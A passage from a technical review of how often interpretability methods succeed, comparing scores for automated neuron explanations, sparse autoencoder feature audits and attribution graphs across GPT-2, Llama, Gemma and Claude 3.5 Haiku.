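An explanation with these errors can still get a high simulation score, because random texts rarely reveal that an explanation is too broad. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000", but its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". If one text in 1,000 contains "2001", the five random texts in OpenAI's test have only a 0.5% chance of revealing the mistake.

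Among the 300 neurons, the simulation score had a correlation of −0.1 with F1, so it did not help identify the more accurate explanations. But these neurons all scored between 0.8 and 1, and a narrow range weakens any correlation. Scores might still separate good explanations from bad ones across the whole network.

Vague wording made some explanations hard to test. More than 30% of the explanations in OpenAI's release contain the phrase "related to". An explanation such as "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" leaves it unclear whether the neuron should fire on a question mark.

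The researchers then tested whether the neurons affect the model's output as their explanations imply. For example, the model completes the prompt "The year after 2023 is" with "2024". The researchers would replace a neuron's activation on this prompt with its activation on "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron encodes the year, the model should now answer "2001".

Because a concept may be spread over many neurons, they ran such tests on groups of neurons. They chose numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations, which together cover 27% of all the explanations. For each concept, they ranked the neurons in a layer by how strongly GPT-4's explanations linked them to it. They compared the top-ranked neurons with random neurons and with neurons whose activations correlated most closely with the relevant words.

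On most tasks, neurons chosen by explanation had no more effect than random ones. For numbers they had more effect, but still far less than neurons chosen by correlation. Choosing by correlation had an advantage because it used activations on the test prompts themselves, but its success shows that influential neurons existed and that the explanations mostly failed to identify them. Huang and colleagues found no task on which changing a single neuron changed the answer as expected.

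OpenAI had also tested some explanations by intervention, and Atkinson and Feucht give the formula in terms of changes to the model's predicted probabilities:

ablation score = 1 − (change when simulated activations replace real ones) / (change when the neuron's average activation replaces real ones)

OpenAI found the ordinary simulation score to be a reasonable proxy for the ablation score, which takes more compute. This need not contradict Huang and colleagues' results, because the two tests measure different things. The ablation score is relative to the neuron's own effect. If a neuron hardly influences the output, an explanation can reproduce that influence almost perfectly and score close to 1, even though changing the neuron would never change an answer.

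### Descriptions of every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B

In October 2024, Choi and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce published descriptions of all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Neurons in this model can have strongly positive or strongly negative activations, so each neuron has two descriptions, one for each sign. The project cost about $21,000, or less than five cents per neuron.

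The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o-mini to write descriptions, and it wrote 25 for each neuron and direction. A simulator they had also trained scored the descriptions, and they kept the best one. Scores for the same neuron can vary widely. For one neuron, five descriptions from an explainer not trained for the task scored between 0.01 and 0.86. The best listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", while the worst mentioned technical information and official documentation.

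The researchers then compared the descriptions with human ones on 100 randomly sampled neurons. Four people had written trial descriptions, and the one whose descriptions scored highest, a study author, described all 100 neurons. This annotator could see the simulator's scores and tried about three descriptions per neuron, spending about 3.6 minutes on each neuron.

| Simulator | Automated descriptions | Human descriptions | Neurons where the automated one scored higher |
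|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for the task | 0.61 | 0.55 | 75 of 100 |
| Llama 3.1 70B with OpenAI's prompting method | 0.38 | 0.34 | 65 of 100 |

The trained simulator may favour the automated descriptions, because it learned from similar ones. Choi and colleagues therefore repeated the test with the prompted model, and the automated descriptions kept a small lead that was unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.02). The comparison is still uneven, because each automated description was the best of 25 attempts, while the others were the best of about three. Scores rose steadily as the automated explainer made more attempts, so the extra attempts may explain some of its lead.

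An average score of 0.61 is also compatible with very different success rates. No neuron would reach OpenAI's mark of 0.8 if all of them scored 0.61, but 50% would if half scored 0.90 and the rest 0.32. In several layers of Llama, the scores did form two separate groups. Llama's average score fell from layer 1 to layer 11 and then rose, whereas in GPT-2 XL scores fell with depth.

Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their tests mostly used the neurons' strongest activations. They also found that some neurons whose descriptions were about the Bible were active on texts with no biblical content, so the descriptions can miss much of what a neuron responds to.

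One remedy is to allow a neuron several explanations. *NeuronScope* (2026) describes a system in which language models sort a neuron's strongest firings into groups with different meanings, explain each group separately, and revise the explanations using the neuron's activations. This suits polysemantic neurons, but it makes the success rate harder to define. A neuron with four meanings, three of them well explained, could count as a success, a failure or three quarters of a success. Researchers need to choose how to count such neurons before they report a rate.

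### Why the scores do not form a trend

Average scores for neurons appear to have quadrupled between 2023 and 2024, from 0.151 to 0.61. The table shows how much else changed.

| Neurons | Explanations | Simulator | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of GPT-2 XL | GPT-4, OpenAI's release | GPT-4 | 0.151 |
| 400 of GPT-2 XL (Chen) | GPT-4, OpenAI's release | GPT-4 | 0.160 |
| The same 400 (Chen) | GPT-4, OpenAI's release | Jev | 0.197 |
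| 480 of GPT-2 XL, ten per layer (Lee and colleagues) | GPT-4, newly written | GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 0.121 |
| 100 of Llama 3.1 8B (Choi and colleagues) | Best of 25 | Prompted Llama 3.1 70B | 0.38 |
| The same 100 (Choi and colleagues) | Best of 25 | Trained Llama 3.1 8B | 0.61 |

Changing the simulator can change the average score considerably, even when the neurons, explanations and texts stay the same. In Chen's comparison, Jev scored 23% higher than GPT-4. Most of that lead came from predicting which texts had higher activations overall, rather than which tokens within a text did. Jev had no advantage when Chen compared the order of the activations instead of their size.

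For Llama, the trained simulator scored 0.23 higher than the prompted one, which is half of the 0.46 difference between the 2023 and 2024 averages. The other half doesn't measure progress in explanation either, because the network and the texts also changed. OpenAI used equal numbers of strongly activating and random texts, while Choi and colleagues selected their descriptions using 20 strongly activating texts and five random ones. They also tried OpenAI's original format for showing activations to the explainer. It scored lower than their own format but still above the 2023 average of 0.151, so some of the increase must come from the new setting.

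The human baselines aren't comparable either. GPT-4 did worse than people in 2023, and the automated descriptions did better than people in 2024, but OpenAI's human explanations came from contractors, while Choi and colleagues' came from a researcher who could see the scores. Automated explainers may well have improved relative to people, but these two results can't show by how much.

To measure progress, researchers need to score old and new explanations of the same neurons with the same simulator and texts. Lee and colleagues did this for five prompt formats. Showing the text followed by a list of the tokens that strongly activated the neuron raised GPT-3.5's average score on random neurons from 0.096 to 0.125, and GPT-4's from 0.121 to 0.124. These gains are much smaller than the apparent rise to 0.61, but they come from changing only the prompt.

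### Small groups of neurons that control a behaviour

More recent work questions whether neurons are the wrong thing to explain, as many researchers had concluded. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the smallest set of units, or circuit, that accounts for a behaviour. They used the subject–verb agreement task from Marks and colleagues, and measured how well a circuit reproduces the model's choice of verb by its faithfulness:

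faithfulness = [m(circuit) − m(nothing)] / [m(whole model) − m(nothing)]

Here m is the model's preference for the correct verb over the incorrect one. To calculate m(circuit), the researchers set every unit outside the circuit to its average activation. For m(nothing), they did this to all units. If the preference is 5 for the whole model, 4.5 for the circuit and 0 when all units are set to their averages, faithfulness is 0.9. They also removed the circuit and kept the rest, which should eliminate the preference if the circuit is complete.

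In Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons achieved nearly perfect results on both tests, and circuits made of sparse autoencoder features were no smaller. Arora and colleagues give two reasons why neurons had looked worse in earlier work. Earlier comparisons used the output of an MLP layer, where the neurons' activations are already mixed together. Switching to the activations themselves made circuits about 100 times smaller. Estimating each neuron's influence more accurately closed the remaining gap.

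A small circuit can still be uninterpretable, since each of its 200 neurons could be impossible to describe. To see whether the neurons made sense, the researchers repeated the Dallas example from Lindsey and colleagues, using Choi and colleagues' descriptions. They found 257 influential neurons and picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions, which fell into six groups, including "Texas", "capital" and "say Austin". Changing the activations of five groups changed the model's answer in the expected way, but changing those of the "state" group didn't alter its top answer.

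Changing the activation of one neuron, described as "the phrase 'is' when referring to state capitals", made the model answer with the state instead of the capital in most of a set of 50 similar questions. Huang and colleagues had found no single neuron with this kind of influence, but they chose neurons by their explanations, while Arora and colleagues chose them by their measured effect on the output. Huang and colleagues' results suggest that the selection method matters, because neurons chosen by correlation had much larger effects than those chosen by explanation.

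The researchers picked the 23 neurons, 9% of the 257, by hand because their descriptions fitted the task. They didn't judge whether the other 234 descriptions were accurate, so the 9% isn't a success rate. Scoring random samples from the 257 and from the whole network in the same way would show whether influential neurons are easier to explain than typical ones.

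## Success rates for randomly chosen sparse autoencoder features

After presenting their case studies, Bricken and colleagues ran a blinded audit of features and neurons from their one-layer model to test how far the findings held outside "those cherry-picked features". Other researchers have since rated or scored random features from much larger models, but with different exclusions, judges and criteria.

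### The 2023 audit

One of the researchers scored features and neurons blind with the 14-point rubric. The team had divided the activation range of each feature or neuron into 11 evenly spaced intervals, but scoring was slow, so he covered only 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons, an average of about 2.5 each.

The median feature interval scored 12. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that the rater couldn't form a hypothesis about what it represented. Therefore, at least half of the feature intervals exceeded the researchers' passing mark of 8, and at most half of the neurons did.

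The success rate for intervals can differ from the success rate for features. Suppose 100 features have three scored intervals each, and every feature passes on its two stronger intervals but fails on the weakest. Then 67% of intervals pass, but no feature passes on all three. Because the rubric sums its points, a feature with full marks for confidence, output tokens and specificity scores above 8 on an interval even if none of the activating tokens there fit the interpretation.

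Bricken and colleagues did find that strong activations fitted the interpretations better than weak ones. They suggest that a learned direction may lie at a slight angle to the ideal one. If the angle is θ, the feature's activation is roughly:

activation = a cos θ + b sin θ

Here a is the strength of the intended concept, and b is the strength of an unrelated concept in the direction of the error. For an error of 20 degrees, the activation is 0.94a + 0.34b. At the same strength, the unrelated concept alone can produce only about a third as much activation as the intended concept, so it would appear mainly among the weaker activations.

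Kissane and colleagues saw the same pattern in a feature that predicts "board". The feature fires on the second "black" in a text that has already used the word "blackboard". Its strong activations almost always fitted this description, but many of its weak ones didn't. They give three possible reasons:

- The program that they used to recognise the pattern missed looser versions of it.
- The dictionary, with about 16,000 features, was too small, so some concepts had no feature of their own and appeared as weak activations of several others.
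- Superposition makes some interference between features unavoidable.

They also argue that strong activations matter most because they have the largest effect on the model's predictions. This is a good reason to tolerate messy weak activations when explaining the model's output, but not when treating every activation as a sign that the concept is present, because weak activations can be much more common than strong ones.

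Bricken and colleagues also ran two automated tests with the language model Claude. In one, Claude explained each unit and then predicted its activations on 60 new pieces of text. The predictions were significantly better for features than for neurons.

The other test used the same explanations to predict each unit's effect on the output. Claude saw a token and decided whether the unit should make that token more likely to come next. Half of the tokens were ones that the unit strongly promoted, and half were random, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons. If Claude knew the answer for a share k of the tokens and guessed the rest, then:

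accuracy = k + (1 − k)/2

This gives a k of 48% for features and 16% for neurons. The gap is good evidence that features are more interpretable than neurons, because Claude wrote the explanations without seeing any output tokens. The 48% figure also means the typical explanation failed to predict about half of a feature's effect on the output.

### Blinded comparisons of dictionary designs

The usual way to train a sparse autoencoder penalises the size of its feature activations, which makes them systematically too small. Suppose a feature should have an activation of 1, and training minimises the squared error plus the feature's activation f, giving (1 − f)² + f. The minimum is at f = 0.5, half the correct value. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, avoided this with a design that determines whether a feature is active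 separately from how active it is, and applies the penalty only to the first step. The new autoencoders needed about half as many active features per token to reconstruct the model's activations equally well.

The researchers then tested whether this improvement made the features less interpretable. They trained Gated and standard dictionaries on the attention layers, MLP layers and residual stream of Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B, at several depths. Five people rated 150 random features from Pythia, and seven rated 192 from Gemma. Each rater saw equal numbers of Gated and standard features from the same places in the model, in random order. The raters didn't know which dictionary or layer a feature came from, although they rated Gemma's attention features separately because of a technical problem.

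For each feature, the rater answered yes, maybe or no to whether it had an explanation, particularly for its strongest activations. The researchers scored these answers as 2, 1 and 0 points and compared matched pairs of Gated and standard features. Gated features scored 0.13 points higher on average (90% confidence interval 0 to 0.26), equivalent to moving 13 of every 100 features up one step, such as from "maybe" to "yes". The researchers conclude that Gated features are at least comparable to standard ones, but not that they are definitely better.

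The advantage was larger for MLP layers, at 0.40 points (p = 0.003), and close to zero for attention layers and the residual stream. The p-value for MLP layers remains below 0.01 after correcting for three tests. The average of 0.13 may therefore combine a real improvement in MLP layers with no change elsewhere. The ratings also seemed to differ between raters, which is another reason to trust the matched comparison more than the absolute ratings.

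The share of live features varied widely between these dictionaries. At layer 27 of Gemma's MLPs, 0.6% to 1.7% of features were alive in the standard dictionaries, compared with 3.5% to 6.1% in the Gated ones. Even if every live feature at that layer had a good explanation, the success rate across all features in a standard dictionary would be below 2%. At layer 20, more than 99% of features were alive in nearly all of the Gated dictionaries.

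Later in 2024, several of the same researchers compared Gated dictionaries with two other designs, TopK and JumpReLU, on Gemma 2 9B. A TopK dictionary keeps a fixed number of the most active features on each token. A JumpReLU dictionary gives each feature its own threshold and sets activations below it to zero. Five raters each judged one feature from each of 81 dictionaries, 405 features in all. The dictionaries covered the three designs, three layers, three parts of the network and three levels of sparsity. This time, the raters saw examples from the whole activation range and decided whether each feature was mostly monosemantic (had a single meaning). They again answered yes, maybe or no.

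The three designs received similar ratings, but the study could have missed a moderate difference. With 135 features per design, the margin of error on a difference between two success rates near 50% is about 12 points. The researchers also had the language model Gemini Flash explain 1,000 features from each of 154 dictionaries and predict their activations. JumpReLU features scored slightly higher than Gated ones on average, but scores varied far more within each design than between designs. A dictionary with random weights scored much lower, though still clearly above zero. All these scores are probably too high, because Gemini Flash made its predictions on the same texts it had used to write the explanations.

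The yes, maybe and no answers in the two studies shouldn't be averaged, because the same feature could get different answers depending on how it is judged. A feature that is easy to interpret when it activates strongly but not when it activates weakly could get a "yes" if the rater considers mainly the strongest examples, but a "maybe" or "no" if the rater asks whether it has a single meaning across its whole range.

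### Features from attention layers

Kissane and colleagues used a stricter standard and reported a success rate for each layer. They trained dictionaries on the output of attention layers, and two of them inspected 30 random features from each dictionary, excluding features that didn't fire at least once in 100,000 inputs. For each feature, they looked at the 20 texts that activated it most, random texts that activated it less, and the output tokens it promoted. They could also see which earlier tokens and which attention heads (separate units in an attention layer) had contributed to the activation. They counted a feature as interpretable only if they noticed a clear pattern in all 20 top texts and throughout the weaker examples.

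In GPT-2 Small, the average success rate was 80% (288 of 360 features), with a 95% confidence interval of 76% to 84%. Rates for the 12 individual layers ranged from 60% to 97% and are much less certain. For the 60% in layer 8, the researchers give an interval of 41% to 77%.

In the first six layers, 160 of 180 features passed (89%), compared with 128 of 180 (71%) in the last six. The 95% interval for the difference is about 10 to 26 points, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The layers are pooled here because 30 features per layer are too few to show this pattern reliably.

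A likely reason is that later features are more abstract. The researchers inspected the main features of all 144 attention heads and found mostly single tokens, word pairs and grammar in the first four layers, and more complex concepts in the middle ones. They warn that raters may miss abstract features. But features became less abstract again in the last layers, and the success rate in the final layer was only 63%, so abstractness probably isn't the whole explanation.

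Paulo and colleagues found a different pattern using automated scores. In the residual stream of Gemma 2 9B, scores were lower in the earliest layers and roughly constant after that. The two studies examined different models and parts of the network and used different judges, so it is unclear which difference causes the disagreement.

Kissane and colleagues also tested one type of explanation automatically. The "board" feature belongs to a family of features that each predict a particular next token because it followed the current token earlier in the text. In a two-layer model, they found 586 features, about 5% of the live features, that depended mainly on an attention head known for this behaviour. For each one, they identified the token it promoted most and took 200 texts containing that token. The feature passed if it fired in more than 60% of the places where the explanation predicted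 it would.

Of the 586 features, 450 passed (77%), compared with 3 of 500 features that hardly depended on that head. The low rate in the control group makes this strong evidence that the explanation fits most of the family. The researchers chose the features for their connection to a head that performs the predicted behaviour, so the 77% isn't a success rate for the dictionary.

### Turning automated scores into success rates

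Paulo and colleagues built their automated method to explain millions of features, and tested its settings on samples of more than 500. Llama 3.1 70B wrote each explanation from 40 activating texts, then judged it on 100 activating and 100 non-activating examples. They report the median score and the range of the middle half of scores for each set of features. These figures show what share of features reach a given score. If the middle half runs from 0.67 to 0.86, then 75% of features score at least 0.67 and 25% at least 0.86.

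The table shows the results for fuzzing, where guessing would score about 0.5.

| Units explained | Mark that 75% reach | Mark that 50% reach | Mark that 25% reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, 262,000 features | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 131,000 features | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 16,000 features | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| Gemma 2 9B, neurons | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, neurons | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
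| Dictionary with random weights | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Explanations assigned at random | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.57 |

For the neuron rows, the researchers counted only the 32 most active neurons on each token as active, which makes neurons more comparable to features. Neurons scored lower without this limit. Even with it, Llama's neurons scored hardly better than the random dictionary.

At a pass mark of 0.67, 75% of features in the larger Gemma dictionary succeed, compared with fewer than 25% in the random dictionary. At 0.86, 25% of the Gemma features succeed. By the formula used above for Claude's accuracy, the Gemma median of 0.76 is equivalent to knowing the answer for 52% of the examples and guessing the rest.

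Paulo and colleagues also show explanations of randomly chosen features that were active on one sentence. An explanation about female pronouns and other words for women scored 0.95 for detection and 0.88 for fuzzing. Another, about verbs expressing necessity, ability, preparedness or opportunity, scored 0.63 and 0.59. The lower-scoring explanation sounds reasonable but covers so many words that it helps the judge little. Frequently active features are more likely to appear among these examples, because a feature had to be active on the sentence to be chosen.

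A better explainer might not raise the scores much. For 100 features, explanations written by people had a median fuzzing score of 0.75, almost the same as Llama's 0.76. People did better in simulation, with a median of 0.36 compared with Llama's 0.29. Some of the features that still fail are easier to describe by their effect on the output than by what activates them, so more would pass if either kind of explanation counted.

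### Random features from an image model

Ratings can also depend heavily on how researchers present a feature. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a transcoder on one layer of DINOv3, a model that processes images. They then produced pictures to represent 100 features, drawn at random from those with high activations, in three ways:

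- MACO adjusts an image to activate the feature as strongly as possible, while keeping some of the statistics of natural images.
- DiffExplainer searches for a text prompt that makes an image generator produce activating pictures.
- EnergyDPS, the researchers' own method, uses the feature's activation to guide an image generator directly, without a prompt.

The researchers adjusted all three methods so that their pictures activated the features about as strongly as the top four photographs in a large dataset. They then showed four people and two language models four pictures per feature and method, without saying which method the pictures came from. Each person and model described what the pictures had in common and rated how clear the common element was, from 1 to 4.

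| Method | Average human rating | GPT-5.4 | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| EnergyDPS | 2.92 | 2.90 | 3.09 |
| MACO | 1.92 | 2.09 | 2.57 |
| DiffExplainer | 1.95 | 2.14 | 1.90 |

The features were the same in every row, so the full-point difference between EnergyDPS and MACO comes from the pictures. A low success rate with MACO would therefore be weak evidence about whether the features have clear meanings.

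Average ratings also leave the success rate very uncertain. If a rating of 3 or more counts as a pass, the EnergyDPS average of 2.92 is consistent with a pass rate anywhere from 46% (if 46% of the ratings are 4 and the rest are 2) to 96% (if 96% are 3 and the rest are 1). The same reasoning gives a range of 0% to 46% for MACO. EnergyDPS must have at least as many passes as MACO, but the averages don't show how many features either method makes clear.

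The raters judged whether the pictures shared a clear concept. They didn't use their descriptions to predict which new images would activate the feature, so a clear description could still be too broad or too narrow. Zhou and colleagues also acknowledge that a generator trained on natural images may favour natural-looking explanations and miss unnatural patterns that the model responds to.

### Comparing the results

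The table lists the main results for random features, including two that earlier sections described. The results aren't on a common scale.

| Study | Population | Sample | Judge | Criterion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | One-layer model, without dead and ultra-rare features | 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons | One blinded author | 14-point rubric | Median 12 for features, 0 for neurons |
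| Rajamanoharan and colleagues | Gated and standard dictionaries for Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B | 342 features | Five and seven blinded raters | An explanation exists, mainly for strong activations | Gated 0.13 points higher on a scale from 0 to 2 |
| Kissane and colleagues | GPT-2 Small attention layers, live features | 360, or 30 per layer | Two authors | Clear pattern in the top 20 texts and weaker ones | 80% |
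| Kissane and colleagues | One attention layer of Gemma-2B, live features | 30 | Two authors | Same | 66% |
| Paulo and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B, 131,000 features, with enough activating texts to test | More than 500 | Llama 3.1 70B | Fuzzing accuracy | 75% reach 0.67 and 25% reach 0.86 |
| Korznikov and colleagues | Fully trained BatchTopK dictionary, live features | 200 | GPT-4o-mini | Telling activating texts from random ones | Average accuracy 0.90 |
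| Meng and colleagues | One layer of Gemma 3 27B | 200 | Inspection by hand | Coherent pattern in the top texts | 22.5% |
| Zhou and colleagues | One layer of DINOv3, high-activation features | 100 | Four people and two models, blinded | Clear shared concept, from 1 to 4 | Average 2.92 from people, with the best method |

The largest disagreement is between the 80% rate for GPT-2 Small and the 22.5% rate for Gemma 3 27B, both from people inspecting random features. Chance can't explain the gap, because the 95% interval for the lower rate is 17% to 29%. The stated criteria can't explain it either. Kissane and colleagues, who reported the 80%, also required a feature's weaker activations to fit the interpretation, which should have lowered their rate.

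Several other differences could matter. Kissane and colleagues excluded dead features. They could also see which earlier tokens contributed to a feature and how the feature affected the output, which may have helped them notice a pattern. The studies used different parts of the network, and the two groups may have had different ideas of what counts as a pattern. Gemma 3 27B is also about 200 times larger than GPT-2 Small, so its features may be harder to recognise.

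The success rate can also change greatly for the same features and criterion, as it did when Liu and colleagues' system revised its explanations. A single short inspection or automated explanation may therefore fail for many features that have a good explanation.

### Larger dictionaries and larger models

For a given model, a larger dictionary doesn't seem to make the typical live feature harder to explain. When Paulo and colleagues compared dictionaries of 16,000 and 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, the larger one had slightly higher median scores for both fuzzing (0.76 versus 0.73) and detection (0.74 versus 0.70).

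The larger dictionary's small advantage could disappear if rare features counted as failures. In the researchers' sample of 10 million tokens, about 30% of its features fired 200 times or fewer, compared with around 10% in the smaller dictionary. With a pass mark of 0.73, half of the tested features in the smaller dictionary succeed, or 45% of the whole dictionary if the rare ones fail. In the larger dictionary, judging from the quartiles, about 58% of the tested features would succeed, or 41% of the whole. On text closer to the larger dictionary's training data, only 15% of its features were that rare, and the same calculation gives 50%. The larger dictionary would still have about seven times as many well-explained features in total.

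The tests may also become easier to pass as features become more specific. In one of their larger dictionaries, Bricken and colleagues found more than a hundred features that respond mainly to "the" in different contexts. The explanation "the word 'the'" could get a high fuzzing score for all of them, although it leaves out the contexts that distinguish them.

Large families of simple features can also raise a success rate. Kissane and colleagues point out that larger models may need extremely wide dictionaries if there are many families with one feature per token in the vocabulary. Suppose 60% of the 10,000 features in a dictionary have good explanations. If a larger dictionary adds 5,000 features that each predict one token, and 95% of these have good explanations, the success rate rises to 72%, although the original features are no easier to explain.

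Larger dictionaries capture more of what a layer does. Bricken and colleagues measured this by replacing the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction. Their dictionary of 4,096 features preserved 79% of the layer's contribution to the model's predictions, and one of 131,072 features, trained with a different penalty, preserved 94.5%. The researchers expect each further gain to require more and more features. These percentages include the contribution of features that nobody can explain.

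The evidence on larger models is weaker, because no study in the table changes only the size of the model. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found no significant difference between the ratings for Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B (p = 0.84), but some of the raters differed between the two models. Kissane and colleagues found a rate of 66% for Gemma-2B and 80% for GPT-2 Small, but the interval for Gemma-2B runs from 47% to 83%, which includes the GPT-2 Small rate. The Gemma-2B dictionary also had about 90 active features per token, compared with 21 or fewer for GPT-2 Small. Meng and colleagues' rate of 22.5% is the clearest sign that success rates are lower in larger models, but it comes from one layer and a different procedure.

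Features can remain more interpretable than neurons even if their absolute success rate falls. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, random features from a large commercial model were still more interpretable on average than random neurons. Automated scores alone can't show whether the rate falls, because Heap and colleagues found that these scores became worse at separating trained networks from random ones as the models grew.

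A more direct test would use a family of models trained on the same data, such as Pythia, with the same dictionary design for each. Raters would see random features from all the models in shuffled order, and the researchers would report dead and rare features separately. With 360 features per model and a success rate near 80%, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 8 percentage points between two models.

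## Success rates for prompts: attribution graphs

An explanation of a neuron or feature has to cover every text that activates it, whereas an attribution graph explains one response to one prompt. But a graph can fail in more ways, because its features may be uninterpretable, part of the computation may be missing, or the graph may be too complicated to follow. Lindsey and colleagues report the best-known success rate for these graphs, about a quarter, and its meaning depends on how researchers make and read a graph.

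### Building and reading a graph

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) set out the method in *Circuit Tracing*, the companion to the study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. For the Dallas prompt, "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the steps are:

1. The researchers train the transcoder that replaces the neurons. It is cross-layer, meaning that each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and helps to reproduce the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Haiku's has 30 million features, about 235 of them active on each token.
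2. They run the original model on the prompt and add the error nodes. They also copy the original attention patterns, which determine how much each token position draws on earlier positions, and hold them fixed.
3. They draw a node for every prompt token, active feature, error and likely output, and calculate the edges between them.
4. They prune the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output.
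5. They label the remaining features by reading texts that activate them, and group features that play the same role.
6. They change the activations of whole groups in the original model and check whether its answer changes as the graph predicts.

After step 2, the adjusted replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original because the error nodes correct every difference, so the match is not evidence that the replacement is accurate. Without error nodes, and with attention not held fixed, the best replacement for a smaller 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts.

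The edge from a source s to a target t is:

edge = aₛ × wₛₜ

Here aₛ is the source's activation and wₛₜ is the strength of the connection, with attention patterns held fixed. A feature's total input is the sum of its incoming edges. Suppose a Texas feature has an activation of 2 and a connection of strength 1.5 to a "say Austin" feature, so the edge is 3. If "say a capital" features add 2 and an error node adds 1, the total input is 6, half of it from the Texas feature.

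Pruning uses these shares, ignoring whether an edge is positive or negative. If Dallas features supply 80% of the Texas feature's input, and the "say Austin" feature supplies 40% of the input to the output "Austin", the path from Dallas through Texas has a strength of 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.16. A node's influence is the total strength of all its paths to the output. If the matrix A holds the one-step shares, the matrix of total influence is:

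B = A + A² + A³ + …

Each further power adds paths one step longer. By default, pruning keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output. This typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and the number of edges 500-fold, but hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges often remain.

Grouping reduces this further. In a prompt about a made-up "National Digital Analytics Group", three features responded to "digital" in different cases and contexts. The researchers treated them as one because only the word's first letter mattered for the acronym. In the grouped Dallas graph, some Dallas features also promote Austin directly, in addition to the two-step reasoning through Texas.

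The intervention results were consistent with this explanation. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, the model gave answers that weren't capitals. The researchers had fixed their labels and groups before measuring these effects, so they couldn't adjust them to fit the results.

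However, a successful test supports only the main route through a graph, not the strength of each edge. Some direct effects between features match the graph automatically because of how the intervention works, so the change in the model's answer is the most informative result. Ameisen and colleagues also typically try several layers and use the one with the largest effect, and they often have to set features to values far outside their normal range.

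### What the one-quarter figure estimates

Lindsey and colleagues call their success rate "difficult to quantify". They give no sample size or written criterion, and they chose the prompts themselves instead of drawing them at random. Without a sample size, nobody can calculate a confidence interval, and an interval wouldn't account for the choice of prompts anyway.

The choice of prompts could raise or lower the reported success rate. Anthropic describes the published cases as "simple tasks" representing ten kinds of behaviour, and simple prompts probably make clearer graphs. But researchers may have tried unusually difficult prompts because the behaviour interested them. Suppose graphs succeed on 40% of short factual prompts and 10% of all others. A team that tries equal numbers of each will report a success rate of 25%. If 5% of ordinary prompts are short factual ones, the rate for ordinary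 use is 11.5%.

The criterion could also count a correct graph as a failure or a wrong one as a success. A graph may correctly show that a model predicted a common phrase from its first word, yet give no satisfying insight because there was little to discover. A wrong explanation can also be satisfying. Ameisen and colleagues made many labelling mistakes even for addition, where they could later check each feature on every pair of numbers below 100. For example, they had taken one feature to mean "the sum ends in 5", but it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9.

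The one-quarter success rate is therefore best read as a rough estimate of how often experienced researchers, using this transcoder on this model, learned something from prompts they considered worth trying. A team with similar skills and prompts might expect to build about 40 graphs to get ten good case studies. Lindsey and colleagues report that, when the method works, the overall picture is usually clear within one to two hours, before any follow-up tests.

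Even the successful cases capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved, so the success rate of a quarter doesn't mean that people understand a quarter of the model's computation. The rate also doesn't estimate how much of Haiku's behaviour on ordinary prompts they can explain.

### Planned words in about half the poems

In one case study, Haiku completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active on the line break, before the second line began. Suppressing the "rabbit" features there made the model end the line with "habit" instead. This is good evidence that the model had planned the rhyme.

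Lindsey and colleagues found such features in about half of the poems they investigated. They give two possible reasons for the other half: the transcoder may lack features for the planned words, or the model may not always plan. If the features they found are all real plans, then:

share of poems with planned-word features = share with a plan × share of plans that the features capture

A result of 50% could mean that the model plans in half of the poems and the transcoder captures every plan, or that the model always plans and the transcoder captures half of the plans. Even if the poems were a perfect random sample, the true share of poems in which the model plans could be anywhere from 50% to 100%.

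The researchers also randomly sampled 25 poems and activated features for "rabbit" or "green" at the planning position. The model ended its line with the chosen word in 70% of cases. This measures how often the model follows a plan it is given, rather than how often it plans on its own. The figure may be too high, since one published example for "rabbit" ends in "hare".

Hanna and Ameisen later made the criterion more explicit. According to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), they required a planning feature to represent the word before the model writes it and to causally affect whether the model writes it. A fixed test makes rates from different models easier to compare, though it would still miss some plans if the transcoder lacked the relevant features.

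### Why graphs fail

Fixed attention patterns are one major cause of failure. Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph shows "Sally" features promoting the word "Sally", but not why the model drew on that earlier word rather than another. Similarly, for a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" back to the option labelled B but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

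Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. Each attention head gives every pair of token positions a score that helps determine how much information moves between them. They split this score into contributions from pairs of features:

attention score = Σᵢ Σⱼ qᵢ kⱼ (dᵢᵀM dⱼ) + terms for constants and errors

Here qᵢ is the activation of feature i at the receiving position, kⱼ is the activation of feature j at the earlier position, the d's are the features' directions, and M contains the head's weights. A large term means that two features together draw attention to the earlier position. The researchers also calculated how much each head contributed to each edge of the graph.

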